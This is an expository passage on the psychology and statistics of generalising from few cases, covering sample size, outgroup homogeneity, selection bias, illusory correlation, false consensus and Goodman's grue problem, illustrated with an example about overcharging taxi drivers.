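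People do much better when a question concerns a single sample than when it concerns the averages of many samples. In 1990, Well, Pollatsek and Boyce described two army registration centres, one measuring 25 men a day and the other 100, in a country where the average man is 5 feet 9 inches tall. Asked which centre's average on a given day would be closer to the national one, 59 per cent of students correctly chose the larger. Asked which would have more days with an average above six feet, only 8 per cent correctly chose the smaller. Both answers follow from the fact that the averages of small samples vary more. People also do better when the outcome is extreme. Most know that a hospital with five births a day will have more days with only boys than one with 15.

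A visitor may understand that ten taxi rides are a better guide to a town's drivers than two, yet not realise how often two rides mislead. If one driver in five overcharges, 36 per cent of visitors who take two rides will be overcharged on at least half of them, compared with 3 per cent of visitors who take ten.

### What makes people notice a sample

Nisbett and colleagues think, more broadly, that people have rough statistical rules but use them only when they can see that chance is at work, as with dice or a football's bounce. A person we meet does not look like a sample. Kahneman suggested to them that we expect a short interview to give a "hologram" of a person, when it shows only a few of the things that person might have said and done.

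They tested the idea on 157 students with a story about David, who has to choose between two colleges. His friends at a small college love it and his friends at a famous university complain, but David visits each for a day and likes only the university. Most of the students (74 per cent) advised him to go there, trusting his one day over the experience of several friends. In another version, David lists everything he might see on each campus and chooses what to visit by dropping a pencil on the list. This makes his day a better sample, yet only 56 per cent advised the university, because the pencil reminded students that he saw only a few of many possible things.

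People also wrongly think that a sample is good if it covers a large part of the group. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel described an urn with 10 beads and another with 100, and asked whether it would be easier to judge the small one after nine draws or the large one after fifteen, with each bead put back after its draw. Of 110 people, 72 chose the small urn, although fifteen draws give better evidence. Coverage does matter when a visitor has ridden with nine different drivers from a cooperative of ten, since only one driver remains unknown. For large groups, the share covered is almost irrelevant. A visitor learns about as much from twenty randomly chosen drivers in a city with 14,000 taxis as in one with 1,000.

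### Three cases in a narrow group

A few cases can also be enough because of where they fall. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths explained why in 2001 in a Bayesian account of generalisation, in which a learner judges each hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand and how probable it makes the evidence.

Suppose the hotel keeps a book of complaints about taxis. The clerk is sure that either all 40 drivers overcharge or only the eight who wait at the station do, and at first thinks "all 40" is ten times as likely. The clerk picks complaints from the book at random, and each is equally likely to be about any driver who overcharges. The chance that a complaint is about a particular station driver is 1/40 if all 40 overcharge and 1/8 if only the eight do. Each complaint about a station driver therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "only the station drivers"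 by five.

| Complaints, all about station drivers | Odds of "only the eight" against "all 40" | Probability of "only the eight" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 5 to 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 25 to 10 | 71% |
| 3 | 125 to 10 | 93% |

Tenenbaum and Griffiths called this the *size principle*. Among hypotheses that fit all the examples, narrower ones are favoured, and more strongly with each further example. If all 40 drivers overcharged, there would be only a 1 in 125 chance that all three complaints were about station drivers. So more cases lead the clerk to a stronger conclusion about a smaller group.

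Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found in 2007 that adults and small children learn words in roughly this way. They often applied a made-up word to other dogs after hearing it used for one Dalmatian, but mostly used it only for Dalmatians after hearing it used for three.

The arithmetic holds only if the complaints could have been about any driver who overcharges. A visitor who always takes a taxi from the station will meet only station drivers, whoever else overcharges, so meeting three dishonest ones doesn't favour the narrow hypothesis. Xu and Tenenbaum found that learners make a similar distinction, narrowing a word's meaning more when a teacher who knew the word had picked the three examples than when the learners had picked them themselves.

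### Other people's groups

The students had little reason to misjudge how alike the floridium samples were, but a well-known distortion affects judgments of social groups. People tend to see an outgroup, a group they do not belong to, as more uniform than their own group, the ingroup. Psychologists call this the *outgroup homogeneity effect*.

George Quattrone and Edward Jones tested in 1980 whether this changes how people generalise. They showed students at Princeton and Rutgers universities films of young men making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or in company, or to listen to rock or classical music. At each university, half the viewers believed the men were from Princeton and half believed they were from Rutgers. After seeing one man choose, the viewers estimated how 100 men in the same study had chosen. They generalised more from the one man when they believed he was from the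 other university.

Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 Michigan students and the same films, using Ohio State as the other university. The difference was about as large, but in this smaller sample such a gap in the expected direction would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred. They also asked some students to first list the ten most common subjects of study, and the five most common ethnic and religious backgrounds, at the university the men in their films supposedly came from. These students generalised more, chiefly about Michigan. Thinking about what is typical of their own university had made its students seem more alike.

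Princeton students can reasonably generalise more about the other university, because they have already met hundreds of Princeton men and one more should hardly change their estimate. Suppose that ρ is 0.05 for both universities and that the students expect half the men at each to choose rock. Seeing one man choose rock on film should raise their estimate for an unfamiliar university from 50 to 52.5 per cent. For a university where they already know the tastes of 100 men, split equally, the estimate should rise only to 50.4 per cent. The experiment shows that people generalise differently about outgroups, but psychologists have to ask about variety directly to show that people see outgroups as more uniform.

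In 1982, Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart compared how insiders and outsiders judged three sororities, which are women's social clubs at American universities. The members of each sorority thought it more varied than the women in the other two did. Both groups were judging the same women, so a real difference in variety cannot explain the gap.

Sometimes a group that seems more varied really is. Guinote (2002) brought together groups with more and less power, had the members judge one another, and then had observers rate the groups. Some of the observers did not know which groups had more power. Members of the powerful groups did behave more variably, so people in weak positions who see the powerful as more varied than themselves may be right.

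The outgroup homogeneity effect is reliable over many experiments but small on average, and it is weaker for groups that researchers invent in the laboratory than for real ones. It also appears in children as young as five. Shilo, Weinsdörfer and colleagues (2018), in *The Out-Group Homogeneity Effect Across Development*, asked Israeli and German five-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults to find out whether something was true of a whole group by choosing to examine either a sample of similar members or a mixed one. The mixed sample is better evidence, because a trait that turns up in very different members is more likely to be general. At every age and in both countries, people chose it less often for the outgroup (Arabs for the Israelis, Turks for the Germans) than for their own group.

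### How small samples make a group look uniform

Most explanations of the effect concern how people treat what they know. They may want their own group to look varied because variety seems good, or because it leaves room for them to be unusual. They may remember members of their own group as individuals and outsiders as types. They also count themselves as part of the ingroup, and most people think of themselves as distinctive. The order in which people learn about a group matters too. Park and Reid Hastie found in 1987 that people who met members of a group before reading a general description saw more variety in it than people who read the description first. A traveller who reads the guidebook before meeting a driver is therefore more likely to see the group as uniform.

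Konovalova and Le Mens (2017), in *Selective Information Sampling and the In-Group Heterogeneity Effect*, showed that none of this is necessary. They simulated a person who meets members of two equally varied groups, one at a time. Half the meetings are with the person's own group regardless of past experience. In the rest, the person tends to choose the group that has been more pleasant lately, and so can avoid outsiders after a bad experience. As a result, the person samples the ingroup more. The person estimates each group's variance with the standard formula, which is right on average for samples of any size.

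An estimate of variance that is right on average can still mislead. Suppose one taxi driver in five overcharges, so the true variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A visitor who has met two drivers will find them alike 68 per cent of the time and estimate a variance of zero. The other 32 per cent of the time, one driver is honest and the other isn't, and the formula gives 0.5, about three times too much. These estimates average exactly 0.16, but about two visitors in three will think that all the drivers are the same. A resident who has met ten drivers will find them all alike only 11 per cent of the time.

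The simulated trait is a matter of degree, like height, so the distortion is milder. An estimate based on five members falls below the true variance 59 per cent of the time, and one based on fifty members does so 53 per cent of the time. After 15 rounds the ingroup looked more varied than the outgroup in 56 per cent of simulations, where 50 would mean no effect. This rose to 64 per cent if 90 per cent of meetings were with the ingroup regardless of liking, and to 62 per cent in the original set-up if the person used a cruder formula that underestimates variance in small samples. The effect appeared even when the person started with correct beliefs about how varied groups usually are and revised them by the rules of probability. Konovalova and Le Mens (2020) found it under a wide range of other assumptions in a longer paper, *An Information Sampling Explanation for the In-Group Heterogeneity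 Effect*.

The account does not exclude the other explanations, but it means that people can see an outgroup as uniform without being hostile to it. It also explains why small minorities are an exception and tend to see their own group as the more uniform one. Someone whose group has only five members soon knows all of them but can go on meeting outsiders, and so ends up with a larger sample of the outgroup.

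People also decide when they have seen enough. Ziegler and Fiedler, in *Small sample size and group homogeneity*, let participants view traits one at a time before judging a group. They stopped sooner when the traits were negative, extreme and similar to one another, and stopping early made their judgements of the group stronger. A visitor who hears of two vicious drivers and stops asking has a small sample partly because the first cases were so bad.

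Seeing an outgroup as uniform can affect people who never meet that group. *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (Weber, 2026) assumes this perception and models its effects in a firm. An engineer in the model knows how carefully each colleague in her own department prepares for a meeting, but she judges anyone from another department by that department's average, even if she knows the person's name and speciality. Two diligent people who always work together raise their department's average, which can make engineers elsewhere prepare harder for meetings with its other members. In the model, a manager of a large firm who allows for this can get more projects to succeed than if everyone judged each colleague correctly. The paper does not test whether real engineers think this way.

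### What lessons in statistics change

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave 347 adults and high-school students 15 problems in which sample size mattered. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about them. Without training, people mentioned chance or sample size in 42 per cent of their answers. A lesson that used an urn of coloured gumballs to explain the law of large numbers raised this to 56 per cent, three worked examples raised it to 54, and both together raised it to 64. The answers also improved in quality. A single sentence stating the law made no difference, so the lessons did more than remind people of the law.

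Trained and untrained participants together gave statistical answers to 75 per cent of the problems in which chance was obvious, but to only 33 per cent of those about personal impressions, such as whether someone will like a college. Training helped about equally with both. In a second experiment, each person's worked examples came from only one kind of problem, and people improved no more on that kind than on the others. Overall, people gave statistical answers 72 per cent of the time after studying examples in which chance was obvious, 81 per cent after examples about sport and study, and 79 per cent after examples about personal impressions.

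The participants took the problems straight after the lesson and knew that it might help with them, so Fong and colleagues ran a disguised test. They telephoned 193 male students on a statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last, for a supposed survey about sport. One question was why the player named baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. A good answer is that a prize-winning season is partly luck. In the first week 16 per cent of the students gave this kind of answer, and in the last week 37 per cent did. On a question about batting averages, the figure rose from 50 to 70 per cent. On two further questions the course made no difference, and the researchers could not say why.

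A lesson on sample size could also make people too cautious. Fong and colleagues tested for this by including problems with large samples, and trained participants called those samples too small only slightly more often than untrained ones. But none of the problems was like the floridium example, where a small sample is enough because the group is uniform. Someone who has learned only that more cases are better may refuse to believe that the next bank clerk will also ask for two proofs of address.

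### What stressing a group's variety changes

In *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination*, Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011) tried to change how alike people think the members of a group are. In four experiments at a French university, they emphasised the differences among members of an outgroup.

In one study, 63 students corrected the spelling in a travel diary from Morocco that described either "the Moroccans" or separate groups, such as farmers and working women. Two weeks later, students who had read about separate groups saw Moroccans as more different from one another and scored 9 on a 28-point scale of prejudice, compared with 13 for the other students. However, the researchers assigned the diaries to whole classes, and there were only four, so other differences between the classes could have produced part of the gap.

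In another study, 108 women in teams of three exchanged answers with what they thought was a team of Chinese students. The answers they received were made up, and had the same average but were either close together or far apart. Women who saw answers that were far apart kept less for their own team when dividing money and equipment, but they were no more interested in meeting or working with the Chinese students.

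The other two experiments measured how participants treated one person. In one, 43 women sat in a waiting room near a poster that either showed twelve Arab people with different jobs and tastes or advertised fruit and vegetables. Later an Arab woman dropped the contents of her bag in front of them. Of the women who had seen the poster of Arab people, 19 out of 21 helped her, compared with 13 out of 22 of those who had seen the other poster.

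In one experiment, 129 students judged job applications. Half of the students saw the best candidate with a French name and half saw the same candidate with an Arab name. Beforehand, some had looked at photographs of Arab people and written about how they differed, some had written about what they had in common, and some had done neither. When the name was French, at least 95 per cent of students in each group invited the best candidate to an interview. When it was Arab, 96 per cent did so after writing about differences, 64 per cent after writing about similarities and 67 per cent after writing nothing. Writing about similarities made little difference, probably because the students already thought of Arabs as rather alike.

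The job application result is what one would expect if a lower ρ makes people judge the individual, since a student who thinks that Arabs differ a good deal has more reason to go by the candidate's record. But the samples were small, and nobody asked the participants how much they would conclude about the group from one member's bad behaviour, so the experiments support that step only indirectly.

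They also pushed beliefs in one direction without checking what was true. "They are all different" is usually close to the truth for tastes and temperaments. But a visitor who applied it to the fare from the station would expect the next driver to charge something else, even if the office had given all 40 drivers the same printed card.

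## Checking where the cases come from: news, chance meetings and oneself

The rule for one case gives a sound estimate only if the visitor was equally likely to meet any of the 40 drivers. A newspaper story about a crooked taxi driver does not meet this condition, because the reporter chose him for being crooked and could have found someone like him in almost any large city. Treating him as a random driver leads to *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when people are more likely to notice some cases than others. Collecting more stories in the same way does not remove the bias.

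### One case among 100,000 people

Suppose a group has 100,000 members, and each year one in 10,000 of them attacks a stranger. That makes about ten attackers a year, and the chance of a year with none is e^−10, or about one in 22,000. At half that rate, there would be about five attackers a year, and the chance of a year with none would be e^−5, or about one in 148. So at least one attack in a year is practically certain at the higher rate and still 99 per cent likely at the lower one.

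A reader who learns only that some member of this group attacked somebody this year has little evidence about which rate is correct, because such an attack was almost certain at either rate. If the reader thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher rate should rise only from 50 to 50.2 per cent, because the report is 1.007 times as likely at that rate. If the reader had instead picked one member at random and found that this person had attacked somebody, the probability should have risen to 67 per cent, because that finding would have been twice as likely at the higher rate.

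The size of the group greatly affects how strongly a report of "at least one" attacker supports one rate of attackers over another half as high. If λ is the expected number of attackers at the higher rate, the report is 1 + e^(−λ/2) times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

| Members | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one | Chance at half the rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
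| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.95 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% | 1.61 |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 1.000 |

A headline about someone attacking a stranger is fairly good evidence about a village but almost worthless as evidence about a nation, because it only shows that some members attack strangers, which anyone could have guessed from the nation's size.

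A complete count is much more useful, because ten attacks in a year are about seven times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. But this helps only if readers know the count is complete. If an editor prints only the worst attack of each year, readers will see one story a year at either rate.

### Which cases reach the visitor

A visitor can sometimes correct for how the cases reached them. Suppose drivers overcharge on one ride in twenty, and one overcharged passenger in five writes an online review, compared with one in 200 of the others. Then 10,000 rides produce 100 reviews that describe overcharging and about 48 that don't, so about 68 per cent of the reviews describe overcharging, although it happens on 5 per cent of rides.

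To recover the true rate, the visitor can divide the odds in the reviews by how many times more likely an overcharged passenger is to write one. Here that is 40 times, so odds of 100 to 47.5 become 2.5 to 47.5, or a rate of 5 per cent. In practice nobody knows the ratio this precisely, but a visitor who guesses that it is between 10 and 100 will put the rate between 2 and 17 per cent, which is much closer to the true rate than the 68 per cent found in the reviews.

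News reports need the same correction. People tend to think murder is a more common cause of death than suicide, but suicide kills more people in the United States. Tversky and Kahneman attributed such errors to how easily examples come to mind. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, in *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, point out that newspapers are more likely to report a murder than a suicide. A reader who remembered every report equally well would therefore still get the answer wrong.

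Reporters can mislead readers about a group even if every sentence they print is true. Suppose a country has a majority of 900,000 people and a minority of 100,000, and one person in 10,000 in each group commits a serious crime every year. That makes 90 offenders from the majority and ten from the minority. If reporters always mention an offender's background when he comes from the minority, but only one time in ten when he comes from the majority, readers will see ten offenders identified as minority and nine as majority. A careful reader who divides these figures by the sizes of the groups will conclude that people in the minority are ten times as likely to commit a crime. Readers can catch the mistake by asking whether the newspaper would have printed the same story, with the same details, about someone from another group.

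Chance meetings aren't random draws either. Suppose ten of the cooperative's drivers work 60 hours a week and the other 30 work 20 hours. Each group drives 600 hours in total, so a visitor is as likely to get one of the ten as one of the 30. If all ten full-time drivers are honest and half the part-time ones overcharge every visitor, visitors are overcharged on 25 per cent of rides, but 37.5 per cent of drivers are dishonest. The visitor's rides are then a good sample for predicting the next ride, but would tend to underestimate the share of dishonest drivers. The sample becomes even more skewed if the visitor stops taking taxis after a bad ride.

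We see an uneven sample even of the people we live among. Nisbett and Kunda (1985), in *Perception of Social Distributions*, asked students at the University of Michigan to estimate how often their fellow students did 17 things, such as going to parties, getting drunk or playing tennis, and compared the estimates with what other students reported about themselves. The average estimate was clearly too high for 13 of the 17. One likely reason is that students see more of the people who go to parties than of those who stay at home, though some students may also have under-reported their drinking. A typical student's guess about how often others did something was about as accurate as the average of two randomly chosen students' reports about themselves. For attitudes, such as approval of the president, a guess was about as accurate as the average of three to four students' answers. So asking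 a few randomly chosen people can be as accurate as relying on an impression formed over months on the same campus.

### Knowing that a case is untypical

People can generalise from a case even when they have been told it is untypical. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave students an unflattering magazine portrait of a woman in New York who had lived on welfare for many years. They told some students that people of her age typically stay on welfare for about 15 years, which made her an ordinary case, and others that the average was two years and that nine in ten had left within four, which made her very unusual. Both groups had a lower opinion of welfare recipients than students who had not read about her, and the information about typicality made hardly any difference.

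In a second experiment, students watched an interview with a man they believed was a prison guard. He was humane in one version and brutal in the other. Students who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general. Again, it made little difference whether the researchers had described him as typical or unusual. According to Nisbett and Kunda, people drew essentially the same conclusions from a highly biased case as from one in the middle of the population.

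A weakness of the welfare experiment is that its statistics covered only the length of time on welfare. A student could reasonably think that the woman was unusual in that respect but typical in how she lived. This objection applies less to the guard experiment, because the students generalised the same conduct that the researchers called unusual. Neither experiment shows that people ignore typicality completely, because a modest difference is easy to miss with groups the size of a university class.

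The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) that people's samples are usually biased before they start to think, because some things are closer to them or more striking, or because of how they searched. He thought people lack the ability to see this bias and correct for it, so it carries over into their judgements. According to *Data in context* (2021), a paper on decision-making in industry, most of us reason well from the cases in front of us but are poor judges of whether those cases are a fair selection.

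Fiedler and his colleagues tested this by letting people draw cards from a file to find out how often a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. When the file was sorted by diagnosis, people drew far too many cards of women with cancer and gave answers that fitted their cards but not the population. The same error can arise when someone tries to find out how many members of a profession are dishonest by starting from dishonest people. If a reporter interviews ten convicted fraudsters, eight of whom are accountants, and ten honest people, one of whom is an accountant, then eight of the nine accountants in the sample are fraudsters. But the reporter chose to make half the sample fraudsters, so we can't tell from it how many accountants commit fraud.

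Later experiments support Fiedler's account, with limits. In 2009 Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer studied advertisements by investment companies, which tend to show only their most successful funds. Both novices and professional investors judged the companies as if the funds were a fair sample, unless the advertisement made it obvious that they had been selected. *Data in context* recommends this remedy of showing how a sample came about. The students who read about the welfare recipient were told that she was unusual but not how she was chosen for the article, which may partly explain why the information had so little effect.

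The economist Benjamin Enke tested whether people allow for missing cases that are easy to work out. In a simplified version of his task, six players each receive a number between 50 and 150. One of them has to estimate the average of all six, but sees only the numbers on the same side of 100 as their own. Someone who holds 130 and sees 110 and 150 knows that the other three numbers are below 100, where the average would be about 70. The best estimate is therefore 100, but a person who forgets the three hidden numbers will answer 130. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), a paper on a related kind of error, reports that most of Enke's participants either ignored the selection entirely or allowed for it fully. This suggests that the hard part is thinking of the missing cases, since those who thought of them could do the sum. Some situations seem to prompt the thought, as when the word learners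 in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment took account of who had picked the examples.

### Rare acts and small groups

Even a fair sample can leave people with a worse view of a small group than of a large one. In 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford asked students (40 of them, according to Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Stereotypes*) to read sentences, each describing something a member of "group A" or "group B" had done. The groups were invented, so nobody had an opinion of them beforehand.

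| | Desirable acts | Undesirable acts | Share undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 31% |

The two groups behaved equally well, but the students liked group B less. When they were asked which group had done each act, they assigned about half of the undesirable ones to group B, which had committed a third of them. They also estimated that about 44 per cent of B's acts were undesirable, compared with 34 per cent of A's. Psychologists call this an *illusory correlation*, a link that people see between two unrelated things. In a second experiment, Hamilton and Gifford made desirable acts rarer than undesirable ones, and the students then preferred the smaller group, so the effect cannot be a simple dislike of small groups.

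Hamilton and Gifford thought that rare things stand out. Undesirable acts by members of group B were the rarest combination, with only four among 39 sentences, so they may have stuck in the students' minds. Jane Risen, Thomas Gilovich and David Dunning found in 2007 that a single case can have this effect. Readers spent longer on a sentence about an unusual act by a member of a rare group than on other sentences, and were more likely to wonder whether the group had something to do with the act.

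The rival explanation is that a small sample leaves a weaker impression. The students may have started without an opinion and moved towards "mostly good" as they read. They read twice as much about group A, so they would have moved further. Research on judgements of individuals gives this some support. Fiedler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people formed stronger impressions, good or bad, from longer lists of randomly drawn personality traits.

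The psychologists Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argued in 2019 that a rational person would show some of the same effect. A student who started as if she had already seen one desirable and one undesirable act from each group would, after reading the sentences, expect 19/28, or 68 per cent, of A's future acts to be desirable, and 10/15, or 67 per cent, of B's. The gap is larger if she starts with a firmer belief that good and bad acts are equally common, but it never exceeds 3.3 percentage points. The estimates of Hamilton and Gifford's students differed by about ten points, so this rational caution can explain about a third of the effect at most.

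One way to decide between the accounts is to test people's memory. If rare combinations stand out, people should remember group B's undesirable acts especially well. In 2019 Hilmar Ernst, Beatrice Kuhlmann and Tobias Vogel looked for this advantage and did not find it. Participants' opinions instead matched how they guessed when they had forgotten which group had done what. Someone who knows that most acts were good and that most came from group A may guess that the good acts came from group A and the bad ones from group B.

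The effect is well established. Recent experiments with large samples still produce it when people state their opinion of the two groups, but not on tests meant to capture automatic reactions. This also suggests that people create the link when they work out an answer rather than while reading. All these experiments used invented groups and a few dozen sentences, whereas in real life people have usually heard something about a minority before they meet anyone from it. Still, the experiments show that a small group can get a worse reputation than it deserves from people who wish it no harm and have seen accurate information.

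### One's own behaviour as a sample of one

The one case everyone has without looking for it is their own. A taxi driver who wonders how many of his colleagues overcharge at least knows whether he does. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, studied how people use this knowledge. They asked 80 students at Stanford University to walk around the campus for half an hour wearing a large sign that said either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse without losing the credit they had come for. Each student then estimated how many others would agree to wear the sign.

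| Sign | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both | 60% | 62% | 33% |

Most students on each side thought that they were in the majority. Ross and colleagues called this the *false consensus effect* and found it in smaller matters too. Students who preferred brown bread thought that 53 per cent of students did, while those who preferred white bread thought that 37 per cent preferred brown. Ross and colleagues also cite Katz and Allport's 1931 observation that students who admitted to more cheating thought that more of their fellow students cheated. So a taxi driver who overcharges may be sincere in saying that everybody does it.

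People's own choices also affected what they concluded about others from their choices. Students who had refused to wear the sign drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who wore it than about someone who refused. Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. By the same logic, an honest passenger is likely to see an inflated fare as rare and as a sign of bad character, while a passenger who would have done the same is likely to see it as an ordinary response to the situation.

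The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the effect need not be an error. Two students who give different estimates can both be reasoning well from what they know, even though at most one can be right. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) compares them with two people who each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips. If one draws a blue chip and the other a red one, they should not make the same estimate of the share of blue chips. Someone who thinks one draw should not change the estimate would have to say the same of every later draw, and so would learn nothing from 100,000 draws.

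Someone who thinks every share of students wearing the sign, from 0 to 100 per cent, is equally likely has a *flat prior*. This is the beta distribution with a and b both equal to 1, so the average m is 1/2 and ρ is 1/3. Under the rule for one case, a student with this prior who would wear the sign should estimate 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 2/3, and one who would refuse should estimate 1/3. The gap between the two estimates is 33 percentage points, and in general it equals ρ. The Stanford students' estimates differed by 29 points. That gap was not too large if the students knew nothing else about one another, but they had been living on the same campus.

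Colleagues told Dawes that his argument worked only for small groups, where one person is a large share of the total. He replied that the size of the group is irrelevant, as it is for any other sample. Others may object that nobody is a random draw from the population. Dawes asked why a student's own choice should be less informative about Stanford students than the previous student's choice.

That reply works for a student who is judging other students, but not always for a wider population. Dawes cites a study by the psychologist Stephen Hoch in which consumers predicted the answers to a consumer survey and gave their own opinions too little weight. When business students made the same predictions, their own opinions were a misleading guide because they tended to be the opposite of the consumers'. People should therefore ask whether they could have been picked at random from a group before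 using themselves as evidence about it.

### The part that is an error

If some projection is reasonable, researchers need a way to find the excess. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) compared people's estimates of how many others would answer yes to each of many questions with the actual figures. They tested whether each person overestimated most on the questions they had answered yes to themselves.

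In one of their examples, 70 per cent of filmgoers like each of the actors A and B, and 30 per cent like each of C and D. Someone who likes A, B and C but not D can reasonably guess that A, B and C are more popular than D. If she estimates 80 per cent for each of them and 20 per cent for D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points. The correlation between liking an actor and overestimating his popularity is then 0.66, so she projects too much. If she estimates 60 and 40 instead, her errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10 and the correlation is −0.17, so she projects too little.

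Krueger and Clement gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and asked what percentage of adults would agree with each. Students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they agreed with themselves. The correlation between a student's own answers and the errors in their estimates averaged 0.16, and it was positive for at least two-thirds of the students in every version of the experiment. Some students read an explanation of this bias and a request to avoid it, some saw the correct percentage after each estimate, and some had both. None of this reduced the bias.

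But what little accuracy the estimates had came from projection. The correlation between the estimated and true percentages was 0.07, and it fell to practically zero once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers, so a student who had stopped projecting altogether would have estimated less accurately.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much projection was justified. A student's own answers correlated with the true percentages at 0.18, compared with about 0.32 for an adult chosen at random, since students are not typical adults. Given the 0.18 correlation, estimates by students who agreed with a statement and by students who did not should have differed by about six percentage points. They differed by about 11, so by this estimate roughly half of the projection was justified.

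Dawes raised a statistical objection to such tests. An estimate based on a small sample tends to err in the direction of that sample, even if it is right on average. If five randomly chosen students happen to be heavy, their average weight will overestimate the average for all students. This is true of someone who takes a sample at face value, but someone who starts from a sensible estimate and moves it only as far as the rule allows will make errors unrelated to the sample. Krueger and Clement's test is therefore fair if the starting estimate fits the questions. Dawes accepted that giving one's own answer more weight than another person's is a real error.

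Krueger and Clement tested for that error. They asked 97 students whether criticism hurt them terribly and how many people would say that it did. The students then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random, and could revise their estimates. A student's own answer shifted the final estimate by 21 percentage points, and the stranger's answer shifted it by less than ten. Two conflicting answers should have cancelled out, but students who had said yes and saw a no estimated 59 per cent, while students who had said no and saw a yes estimated 47.

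In their last experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting one participant who had agreed to wear the sign, then three and then twenty. Imagining the first did not change their estimates of the share who had agreed. After twenty, students who would have worn the sign themselves estimated 67 per cent and the others 52 per cent. With a flat prior, twenty agreements in a row justify an estimate of 95 per cent. Replacing one of them with a refusal lowers it by less than five points, under a third of the 15-point gap between the two groups of students.

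The students thus inferred a lot from their own choice and almost nothing from one stranger's. They only had to imagine meeting the stranger, which may explain why they reacted less strongly than the visitor who paid €20 too much for a single ride and called all the drivers crooks. The students in Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett's experiments also reacted strongly to one person, whom they had read about at length or seen on film.

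Some of what looks like projection may arise because people tend to choose friends who resemble them. Someone may therefore know many others who share an opinion that is rare elsewhere. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes an experiment by Luzsa and Mayr in which people who saw a news feed full of views like their own overestimated how much of the public agreed with them. People who were very interested in the topic were more sceptical. The paper describes another study, by Furnas and LaPira, which found that lobbyists and journalists also tend to believe that the public shares their views.

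### Projecting onto one's own group and onto others

People project their own characteristics much more onto groups they belong to than onto other groups. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) combined the results of earlier research. According to *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008), the analysis covered 48 studies. The average correlation between how people described themselves and how they described their own group was 0.46, compared with 0.13 for a group they didn't belong to.

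Some difference is reasonable, because people usually have more in common with their own group. But their own behaviour is often evidence about outsiders too. Dawes and Mulford asked students in Oregon how most students at Berkeley, in California, had answered items on a personality test. The Oregon students were quite accurate when they guessed that the majority had answered as they had, and no better than chance when they guessed the opposite.

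How much people project onto an outgroup also depends on their relationship with it. Riketta and Sacramento had students imagine two work groups that were either cooperating or competing, then repeated the experiment with the psychology departments of two real universities. In both experiments, students judged the other group to be more like themselves when the groups were cooperating. A traveller who has just quarrelled with a driver is therefore badly placed to ask "would I have done that?", although the answer is as informative as it was before the quarrel.

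Leaving oneself out of the sample makes an outgroup look worse than one's own group on the same evidence. Suppose an honest driver with a flat prior on the share of drivers who overcharge learns that another driver has overcharged a passenger. If the other driver belongs to his own cooperative, he has one honest case, himself, and one dishonest case, so he estimates that half its drivers overcharge. If the other driver belongs to the cooperative in the next town, he has only the dishonest case, so he estimates that two-thirds of its drivers do.

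## Choosing the group and wording the conclusion

The man who charged €30 belongs to the cooperative. He is also a taxi driver, a resident of the town and a native of the country, and perhaps a grandfather and a football fan. The ride could count as evidence about any of these groups. The visitor's choice matters a good deal, since the cooperative has 40 members and the nation may have millions. The visitor can easily miss that there is a choice, because outsiders often notice nationality first.

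### Third sons and green emeralds

Nelson Goodman, who invented the example of the bags of marbles, asked in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) why some groups support a generalisation and others do not. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a good reason to expect that other pieces will, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that the others are. Both inferences go from one member of a group to other members, so their logical form can't explain the difference.

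Goodman made the problem harder with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Suppose the date is next New Year's Day. All the emeralds that anyone has examined so far are green, so they are also grue, and they fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones dug up next year will be blue. The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject the word, because someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word with the colours swapped would need a date to define "green".

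Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, because people have used it in far more predictions. This is not much use to the visitor, because people have been making predictions about nations for centuries. Nationality is therefore very well entrenched too, even for behaviour that it does little to predict. Goodman did exclude hypotheses that the evidence has already contradicted, but "they're crooks here" is so vague that almost no evidence would contradict it.

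The philosopher Richard Boyd later proposed that a category supports generalisation when a common cause keeps its members alike. Pieces of copper conduct electricity because of the structure they share. But whatever brought the men into the room was unrelated to how many older brothers they have.

### Following the cause

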